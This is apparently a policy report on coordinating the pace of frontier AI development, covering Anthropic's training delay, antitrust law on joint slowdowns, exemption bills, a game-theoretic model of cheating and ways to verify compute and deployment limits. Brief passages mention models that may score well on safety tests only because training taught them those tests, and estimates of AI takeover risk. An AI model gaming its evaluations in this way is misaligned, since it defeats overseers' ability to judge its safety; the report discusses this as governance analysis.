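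A signal is more convincing if outsiders can check it. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause might just be part of Anthropic's normal cycle, if it had finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the next stage of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick after such a public statement. A third pointed out that moving researchers from capabilities to safety was also a sacrifice. The last two points are reasonable grounds for believing Anthropic, but they are weaker evidence than a report from an embedded evaluator who had seen the training schedule.

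The companies came closest to coordination when Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in and Altman publicly promised within hours to do the same. If both companies do so, each will have more reason to believe what the other says about its training. But the promises concerned a practice, and neither company made its promise conditional on the other's.

The two essays of 30 November show that Anthropic and OpenAI were still far from an agreement on pace. Anthropic wanted a waiting period and government power to block dangerous training, while OpenAI wanted a limit on how far AI surpasses people. Altman and Brockman wrote that every frontier developer should be willing to make their commitment never to surrender human control, but they did not offer to delay a model if Anthropic delayed one.

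### Should the leading company set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf objects that the leading AI company should not decide how fast the whole industry moves. He complains that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by making the whole industry adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses.

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf would rather have the government set the rules. On this view, bank supervisors can do their job because the law puts them there and banks fear large fines, whereas evaluators invited in by a company may end up depending on it.

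Later events partly support Karpf. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. It announced its training delay eleven days later. But OpenAI, which Karpf trusts less, put off going public.

The charge of self-interest fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Anthropic has an interest in a joint limit that would preserve its lead, but by delaying alone it risks losing some of that lead. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have followed the rules. Both positions would expose Anthropic to costs that a purely self-interested company would want to avoid.

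The November essay contains a reply to this kind of criticism, though it does not name Karpf. Amodei's theory is that a company can start a "Race to the Top" by competing on safety, because good practices attract researchers and customers, and rivals then copy those practices. He says that a leading company can pull the others along more strongly, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", and that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading.

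Mowshowitz thinks these admissions undermine the strategy. When Anthropic pushes to stay ahead so that it can set an example, it also pushes its rivals to build more powerful models faster. If a company in second place can still influence the others, it has less reason to fight for first. Mowshowitz also doubts that recruitment is always a reliable guide to what matters, because Anthropic's job candidates may praise whatever they think the company wants praised. Rivals could then copy a practice that few researchers care about.

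Amodei's theory can be tested. If Google, Meta or SpaceX adopted embedded evaluators or a waiting period before any law required them to, that would be good evidence that Anthropic's example works. OpenAI's promise on evaluators supports the theory. No rival appeared to have matched the 14-day wait by early December, but Anthropic had announced it only days before.

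## What antitrust law allows competitors to agree

American antitrust law lets rival AI companies lobby together, warn each other about security flaws and write common tests, but it probably does not let them agree to slow AI development. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason for competitors to stop competing. In September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI arm and Google over calls for a slower pace. AI companies have asked the federal government for an exemption, apparently without success so far.

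### Agreements under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that there was an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

A court can infer an agreement without a document or even a conversation if the facts suggest that each company acted because it had some assurance about the others. But doing the same thing at the same time is not enough. Petrol stations at a crossroads can watch one another's signs and all raise their prices without breaking the law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a judge should dismiss a complaint that doesn't contain facts pointing to an actual agreement.

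Antitrust law left OpenAI free to pause training in August 2026 and Anthropic free to delay its next model in November, because each appears to have decided alone. The legal position would be very different if Sam Altman had called Dario Amodei and offered to wait six weeks as long as Anthropic did too.

Public statements can also amount to an offer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A plaintiff could call this policy statement an invitation to collude. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against such an invitation even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a public call with analysts to propose terms for ending a price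 war with the company's only major rival.

Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", without considering any justification. These include fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up customers and limiting output. Most other agreements go to the rule of reason, which usually has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
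2. The companies show that it also benefited competition, perhaps by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

The choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason often decides the case. Plaintiffs lose most cases under the rule of reason, many of them at the first step. Under the per se rule, companies have almost no defence once a plaintiff proves the agreement. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and the government can prosecute the worst offences as crimes. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials think of the agreement.

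### Why a joint slowdown resembles a limit on output

If four developers each launch a flagship model every three months, customers get 16 new models a year. If the four agree to launch every six months instead, customers get eight and may still pay the same subscription price. Each company can save money on training without worrying that a faster rival will take its customers. An oil cartel works in much the same way when its members agree to pump fewer barrels.

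Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se because it is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The Supreme Court wrote in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that such limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

The US government has challenged an agreement on the pace of technology before. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the country's four largest car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution-control devices. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. The alleged harm, as in a case about an AI slowdown, was that technology had advanced more slowly than it would have under competition. But the case is a better precedent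 for the form of an AI pause than for its purpose, because the car makers were accused of holding back a technology that protected the public, while AI developers would be holding back one they consider dangerous.

A court might still consider the companies' reasons. In the NCAA case, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams can't hold a competition without agreeing on some rules, though the NCAA still lost. Judges are also reluctant to condemn a type of agreement outright when they have little experience with it, and no court appears to have ruled on a safety pause by AI developers.

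The risk also depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developers have reduced the danger to an agreed level. Felstead considers three versions:

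- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- The companies sign an agreement with one another to pause. This carries the greatest risk of per se treatment.

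The terms that would make a pause work would also be the best evidence against it in an antitrust suit. If companies signed an agreement with duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating, a plaintiff could use the document to prove that they had agreed and on what terms. Without it, the plaintiff would have to infer an agreement from indirect evidence, such as the timing of the companies' actions.

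### When the engineers pleaded safety

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so a town planning a bridge could not compare prices from several engineers. The government sued, and the society argued that competitive bidding would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 without deciding whether price competition made bridges less safe. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was bad for engineering. It called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead).

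The Court also thought that an exception for dangerous goods would amount to repealing the Act, because products such as cars, drugs and aircraft parts can cause serious harm if manufacturers make them badly.

This reasoning applies directly to the usual argument for a joint AI slowdown. If OpenAI and Anthropic told a judge that competition forces them to release models before they are safe, they would be making the engineers' argument about a different product. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. Harm to people who aren't customers is a weaker distinction than it seems, since most people who drive across a bridge didn't hire the engineer either. The scale of the possible harm is a better distinction, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on scale.

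The ruling still leaves room for safety rules that help competition work. A common test for hacking abilities, for example, could help customers compare models whose safety they can't judge for themselves. The companies could defend the test as a benefit to competition, which the rule of reason allows. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), where it called for a fuller analysis of a professional body's limits on dentists' advertising because the limits might have protected patients from misleading claims.

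A cap on training is hard to defend in the same way. It would hold back good models as well as bad ones and give customers no new information. The companies would have to argue that less competition is better, and the Court told the engineers to take that argument to Congress.

### Six forms of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

This ranking is a judgement based on the doctrine above, since no court has compared these forms of cooperation for AI.

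| Rank | Form of cooperation | Likely treatment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint lobbying | Protected | A private deal behind the public request |
| 2 | Sharing security flaws | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Conversations that drift to prices or launch dates |
| 3 | Common testing standards | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Tests that favour the companies writing them |
| 4 | Certification of auditors | Rule of reason, with more risk of a boycott | Shutting out qualified auditors |
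| 5 | Agreed release delay | Possibly illegal per se | Keeping finished products from customers |
| 6 | Agreed cap on training | Probably illegal per se | Preventing better products from existing |

Joint lobbying is safest because the Supreme Court decided in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not cover genuine attempts to influence government. Railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and the Court held that their selfish motives did not matter. AI companies can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow them all down. The ruling protects that request, but it would not protect a private agreement to slow down while they wait for Congress to respond.

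Sharing information about security flaws is nearly as safe. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details of an attack reveal little about a rival's prices or plans. A company that learns of a jailbreak can fix its model and still compete just as hard. Fear of antitrust law may nonetheless hold some companies back. An article in Just Security argues that this fear deters useful cooperation, and points to the lack of a coordinated response to distillation, the covert copying of models. But Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together on that problem, so the fear cannot have stopped them entirely.

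Common testing standards carry more risk because a standard can exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though many state and local governments adopted the code as law. Cohere raised a similar worry when it complained about a "cartel" of large laboratories. A test of models' hacking abilities that any developer could take at a reasonable price would be much easier to defend than one that required a computing budget as large as Google's.

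Certifying auditors may influence which AI models customers trust, and it determines which auditing firms get work, so it can affect competition in both markets. In 1988, an appeals court ruled on a manufacturer's complaint that the American Petroleum Institute had delayed certifying its oil-well equipment. The court found no violation, partly because buyers remained free to use uncertified products. AI developers would lose much of that defence if they agreed to hire only auditors their own body had certified. Because there are so few frontier developers, an auditor they all refused to hire might have no other customers for this work.

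An agreed release delay is much riskier because customers would have to wait for products that already existed. The companies' best defence would be to make the delay a small part of a real testing standard, such as a 30-day deadline for an independent body to finish its tests. They could then argue that the delay was necessary to produce reliable results, an argument they could not make for a simple promise that everyone will wait six weeks.

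A cap on training is the riskiest agreement because it limits innovation. It would apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous, and customers might never learn what they had missed. It could also protect the leader by stopping rivals from overtaking it with a larger training run. Such a cap is close to an agreement to stop competing on product quality.

#### Legal protection for standards and joint research

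Two federal laws reduce the antitrust risk of some of this cooperation. One, passed in 2004, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to the work of qualifying standards organisations. If an organisation also notifies the Justice Department and the FTC of its work, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only its actual losses rather than three times that amount.

To qualify for the law's protection, an organisation must develop standards through an open process with a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. A body controlled by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might not meet those conditions. Even if it did, the law would protect only the organisation, not its participating companies. The three founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would therefore still face the ordinary antitrust rules.

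A 1984 law, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, gives similar benefits to companies that do research together. OpenAI and Anthropic could use it to run a joint laboratory that develops ways to detect deceptive models. But the law generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. The companies could not bring a training cap under the law by calling it a research project.

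### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers filed a class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paid subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they live in Florida and California.

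The plaintiffs claim that the four companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They rely mainly on the events of 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours. They also allege that the coordination began to form months earlier, citing the July statement in which employees described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

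That description may help the plaintiffs. Courts are more willing to infer an agreement when a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same. If slowing down first would hurt any of these companies, a later slowdown by all of them would look less like coincidence.

The complaint doesn't challenge a company for slowing down by itself, or companies for asking the government for regulation or an exemption. This focuses the case but makes some of the evidence easier to contest. The July statement, for example, was a request to the US government, so the companies can argue that it was protected lobbying.

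The plaintiffs will also find it hard to prove that the September replies were an agreement. None of the three rivals named a date or a model that their company would hold back, and an agreement without terms is hard to enforce or even describe. Under *Twombly*, a judge could dismiss the complaint for this reason before the plaintiffs got access to the companies' internal messages. The case would become much stronger if it survived that stage and the messages showed private discussions about timing.

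The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. They sued less than a week after the alleged agreement, which left little time for any slowdown to affect ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI still released a new flagship model in November, and neither it nor Google announced a delay to match Anthropic's. Even if the subscribers proved a joint slowdown, an expert would have to estimate how good the models would have been without it and how much less a subscription was worth as a result.

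The lawsuit has therefore probably done more to discourage cooperation than to threaten the companies with damages. A company's lawyers can point out that a few supportive posts were enough to bring a claim and a signed agreement would be far easier to attack. The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and no ruling had been publicly reported by early December.

### The companies' request for an exemption

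Amodei wrote in his essay that the government need not take part in discussions between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies have since approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

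The administration's description of an exemption as a moat, an advantage that keeps competitors out, fits an exemption for common standards better than one for a joint pause. Expensive tests could keep smaller developers out, while a pause by only the largest companies would help smaller ones catch up. But even a real pause could benefit the largest companies, because they would save money on training and have less reason to fear one another.

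Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies were sincere in asking for safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions. The two requests could be consistent, since a company that wants everyone to slow down might accept either route. But an exemption would give the companies much more control than a new law, because they would set the limits instead of regulators.

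Two influential Republican senators rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies at a hearing on 15 September. Josh Hawley said "There is no world in which I will consent" to an exemption that would let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz said companies that fear destroying the world should stop, and that he accused their chief executives of trying to lock in a monopoly. Cruz's advice does not address the companies' main argument that one of them would achieve little by stopping alone.

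Altman, unlike Amodei, saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. He is right about most practices, since OpenAI can admit evaluators, publish its test results and delay its own models without anyone's permission. But a promise to slow down only if Anthropic and Google do so too would still pose a legal problem.

#### What Congress has considered

Some members of Congress had already tried to create a narrower exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. In June, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered a version for the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote another in July, the *Collaboration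 on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). None appears to have become law by early December.

The Schiff–Banks bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or help one another in good faith to reduce listed AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first notified the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing. The listed risks include weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause one of those harms.

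Suppose Google and Anthropic discover that their next models could disable power grids, and want to hold both back for two months. Under the bill, they would describe the danger and the planned delay in a notice, and could then begin the delay without waiting for approval. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so customers might not know why the companies had stopped releasing new models.

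If subscribers sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was essentially their only purpose. Their defence could fail if a memo showed that the delay was also meant to cut costs before a stock market listing. The attorney general could also seek to stop the delay in court by showing that it was likely to increase the overall danger, for example by helping a Chinese developer take the lead.

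The bill's exemption is narrower than critics of a "collusion" law might expect, but it has a weakness. Its protection for sharing information explicitly does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts. The bill has no such explicit limit for agreements to delay, so courts would have to rely on the requirement that safety be the companies' exclusive purpose.

Latta's version would give companies less certainty. It protects exchanging information to coordinate a delay but does not expressly mention an agreement to delay. The attorney general or the FTC could also remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

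An American exemption would not protect the companies abroad either. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement had a much worse purpose than an AI safety pause, but it shows that European officials will also punish rivals for agreeing to limit technical progress.

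Felstead thinks a law ordering developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would be cleaner than an exemption. Companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

### Guidance, review letters and waivers

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, asked a politically varied panel of antitrust experts whether cooperation to slow new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what companies could do. Their views covered a wide range:

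- One expert thought existing law was adequate and that a standards organisation could handle safety within it.
- Another also rejected an exemption, but wanted the government to regulate AI directly because developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives.
- Several favoured guidance. One of them warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition, and another had little confidence in the current agencies.
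- One argued that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition at all, partly because of the engineers' case, and preferred guidance because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.
- One thought any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope.

The panel's preference for guidance makes sense for testing and information sharing, where companies are mostly uncertain about the details. Guidance would do less for a joint pause, because if a pause is illegal per se, officials can decline to prosecute it but cannot make it legal.

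Competitors also have less general guidance than they used to. In 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work. Anthropic had also requested guidance in 2024, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

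A business review letter would give companies a more specific answer. A company or group describes a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014, for example, the department told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a proposed platform for sharing information about cyber threats. In 2020 it promised to answer some requests related to Covid-19 within a week, so it can act quickly when officials consider a matter urgent. The FTC can issue a similar advisory opinion.

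A favourable letter about the planned standards authority or a scheme for sharing dangerous test results would reassure cautious lawyers and force the companies to define what they would and would not discuss. But the department could change its mind, and the letter would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. No frontier developer appears to have announced a letter or an advisory opinion covering safety cooperation.

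Amodei's "narrow waiver" could mean such a letter or real immunity from lawsuits. Agencies generally can't grant that immunity on their own, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a possible route. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

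It is unclear whether slowing AI would count as national defence under the Act. The government would also have to want the agreement, and Trump has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse". They propose a structure for safety talks that could serve until Washington has what they call "real leadership". Trade associations already reduce the legal risk of talks between competitors by using a written agenda, having an antitrust lawyer in the room, keeping minutes and giving sensitive data to a neutral third party. AI companies could adopt those precautions immediately for talks about testing and security. If the talks ended in a promise to delay the next generation of models, however, the minutes would mainly serve as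 evidence for plaintiffs.

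## What an agreement on pace would need in order to hold

Even if Congress had exempted a joint slowdown from antitrust law, companies would keep to it only if they expected to lose more than they gained by cheating. That depends mainly on how soon others would notice a breach, whether any company thinks it is about to win outright, and how fast developers outside the agreement are catching up. In late 2026 the best way to notice a breach was very new, as outside evaluators had started working inside Anthropic only that October.

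### When it pays to keep the promise

Imagine that several companies agree to limit their training. Each must decide every period, say every month, whether to comply or to train in secret. Five numbers describe the choice:

- R is what a company earns per period while everyone complies.
- T is what it earns in a period when it cheats and nobody has noticed.
- P is what it earns per period after the agreement collapses and everyone races.
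- q is the chance that the others detect cheating in any one period.
- d is the weight the company gives to the next period. At d = 0.8, a million dollars next month is worth as much to it as $800,000 now.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The other companies abandon the agreement for good once they detect a breach.

By cheating for one period, a company gains T − R. With probability q the others find out, and from then on it earns P in every period instead of R. Losing 1 in every later period is worth d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Keeping the promise therefore pays when

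q(R − P) × d/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P)).

If cheating for one month isn't worthwhile, cheating for longer isn't either, because a company that escapes detection faces the same choice the next month.

The table gives the lowest d at which the agreement holds when T is 5 and P is 1. In the lower row, the members earn 2 instead of 3 by complying because an outsider has made progress.

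| | Others always detect cheating (q = 1) | One chance in four per period (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure from outsiders (R = 3) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| An outsider is catching up (R = 2) | 0.75 | about 0.92 |

A company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a monthly d of about 0.99, well above the highest threshold in the table, so ordinary business impatience would not break any of these agreements. They are in danger when a company believes the contest may soon be over. If one developer's AI becomes good enough at AI research, that developer might pull so far ahead that the others never catch up. They could then no longer punish it for cheating, and a company that expects to lose such a contest has little reason to value its future share of the agreement.

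In the model, a higher chance that the contest ends in any given month directly lowers d. With q at 0.25 and no outsider, an otherwise patient company would keep its promise unless it put that chance above about 19%. If an outsider were catching up, an estimate of 7% would be enough to make it cheat.

The hope of a decisive lead also raises T. If a month of secret training gave a company a 10% chance of a prize worth 50, T would rise from 5 to 10, and the bar at q = 0.25 would rise from 0.8 to 0.93. A company that thinks an open race could end in catastrophe might value P at −3 instead of 1, which would lower the bar to 0.57 with T at 5. Companies that differ only in how dangerous they think a race is could therefore disagree about whether the agreement is worth keeping.

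These payoffs are invented, and nobody can observe the real ones. The model is useful for showing which changes would help and how they interact. Two older papers cover some of what it omits.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team can skimp on safety to move faster, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Adding teams can make the race more dangerous, and so can hostility between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a little less caution might win.

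Companies in an agreement on pace need to know whether their rivals are complying, but they may behave worse if they know exactly how far their rivals have got. An evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting whether a company had kept within the limit without revealing how good its unreleased models were.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four connect easily to the model: a large shared gain from cooperating (a high R), a small advantage from cheating (a low T), a large shared loss if everybody cheats (a low P), and trust that the others will do their part. The other is low exposure, meaning that a company loses little if it cooperates and its rivals don't.

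The formula above omits exposure, which could decide whether companies sign. At q = 0.25, cheating takes an average of four months to detect, counting the month of discovery. An honest company that was six weeks ahead could lose its whole lead before anyone detected the cheating.

### What companies could limit

The companies would have to choose a limit that evaluators could check and that a company could not easily meet on paper while continuing to race. The main candidates differ greatly on both points.

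| What the agreement limits | How to measure it | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Count the chips and the hours they run, and look for undeclared data centres | Train more efficiently, split a run across sites, or do more of the work after the main run |
| Time between releases | Compare launch dates | Use stronger models privately, or call a major advance an update |
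| Use of new models in research | Register each model with an auditor and check which models researchers are running | Use an unregistered model, understate its abilities, or label the work as safety research |
| Resources spent on improving capabilities | Check logs of how the company uses its chips | Hide the work in another category, or pay an outside firm to do it |

#### Training compute

Agreeing on a limit for training compute seems to have been harder than measuring it. Developers measure it in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training runs above a set level, but their levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the level open.

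A cap on how much computing power each company owns is fairly simple to check in principle. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, a verifier can ask for declarations of ownership and then only has to check for large undeclared clusters of chips. If the rule covers only the development of new models, the verifier doesn't need to know everything that chips used for other work are doing. Cloud providers could classify their customers' work as training or something else, or some chips could be locked into groups too small to be practical for training.

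A fixed cap becomes weaker as training methods improve. If developers made their methods three times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic uses in an illustration of AI progress, the same cap would allow nine times as much effective training after two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar problem with limits on the speed of connections between groups of chips, which are meant to make large training runs impractical. Some newer kinds of training use most of their computing power to produce practice answers and update the model's weights only occasionally, so slow connections would hardly affect them.

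*The Closing Window* (2026) therefore combines a cap on training with restrictions on research, including research that improves general capabilities or makes it easier to spread training over many sites. That would close the loophole, but research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to monitor research, including whistleblowers, reviews of training code, search warrants and intelligence gathering. Some are not ready for use. Companies could adopt the first two in a private agreement, but they have no power to issue search warrants.

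#### Time between releases and Amodei's speed limit

A minimum interval between releases would be the easiest limit to check, since every launch is public. But like a certificate required before release, it would do little against recursive self-improvement, because it would not restrict how a company uses its models internally.

The speed limit in Amodei's second essay applies to that private use. Amodei would still allow some use of AI in AI research. For example, developers have used models for years to write code that filters data, and he regards this as harmless. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next one, without any human understanding the process. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would separate these two cases, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

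annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how an auditor could check a rule of this kind. During training, the developer saves copies of the model. It sends the auditor a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. The waiting period starts when the auditor receives the hash, and until it ends the developer may use that copy only for safety testing. The auditor never needs to see the weights, so the company doesn't risk a leak.

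The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. A company couldn't avoid it by dividing a large advance into many small ones, because the small advances would eventually add up to a substantial one. Someone would still have to judge what "substantially" means. A hash only proves which model the company registered, so the auditor would also have to check that researchers weren't using an unregistered one.

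The wait may not delay superintelligence by much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted postponed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two.

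Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies a 14-day wait by six future generations of Claude and gets 84 days of total delay, generously assuming that all progress stops during each wait. Häggström's main complaint is that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but won't adopt them without a guarantee that OpenAI and other rivals will do the same. The repeated game explains that reluctance, since a company that waits alone takes on the whole disadvantage. Häggström replies in effect that this is the wrong game, because a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do. A company that accepts that premise should put a very low value on winning, and would then have little temptation to cheat.

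#### AI's share of research work

An agreement could also limit the share of research that AI does, but this is difficult to measure even with a company's cooperation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw extensive private data, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to conclude from it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. If the limit were based on that kind of estimate, a company accused of exceeding it could defend a different reading of the same evidence.

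AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes two substitutes that are easier to check. One is to let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies that doubt AI will soon speed up research would expect to lose little by agreeing, because they think the newest models hardly help with it. The public would also get new models before the developers' research teams could use them, which would give people more time to adapt.

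The other substitute is a rule about how companies divide their computing power. In the proposal's example, companies would reserve at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. A developer with a million chips could then use at most 50,000 to make its models more capable. Auditors would check that the customers were real and that the company wasn't training on the output of those customers' sessions.

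A developer might label ordinary capabilities research as safety work, and auditors would find it hard to tell the difference. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A developer that cheated in this way would pay for the research and then give it to its rivals. This lowers T in the model even if nobody catches the cheating, which is useful when an agreement has few inspectors. The drawback is that companies may keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid publishing them, which would make that research less relevant to their real models.

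#### The pacing rule

Amodei's final principle would link pace to safety by letting the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. If companies adopted the same rule among themselves, each could move as fast as its safeguards allowed.

A limit tied to risk is attractive because it restrains only dangerous progress. A fixed limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike, and the AI Futures Project thinks most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak, when it is worth less. The group's early proposals therefore treated a limit on risk itself as the ideal. In its example, independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and each of three companies could run a risk of roughly 1% a month.

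Assessors probably could not measure such a risk well enough to accuse anyone of breaking the rule. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies don't make standardised claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. Good results on tests of a model's behaviour may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. If one assessor estimates a monthly risk of 0.5% and another 3%, a company can say it has kept its promise while its rivals say it has not.

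By December the AI Futures Project was arguing against starting with this approach, and Lifland recommends caps on the computing power used for AI research over Amodei's pacing rule. Caps are probably the better choice for a voluntary agreement. With no government agency to settle disputes about risk by issuing an order, rival companies need a limit clear enough that they would all recognise a breach.

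### Evaluators inside the companies

A company's logs are the best evidence of what it is training, and embedded evaluators could read them. Amodei also wants the evaluators to report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access.

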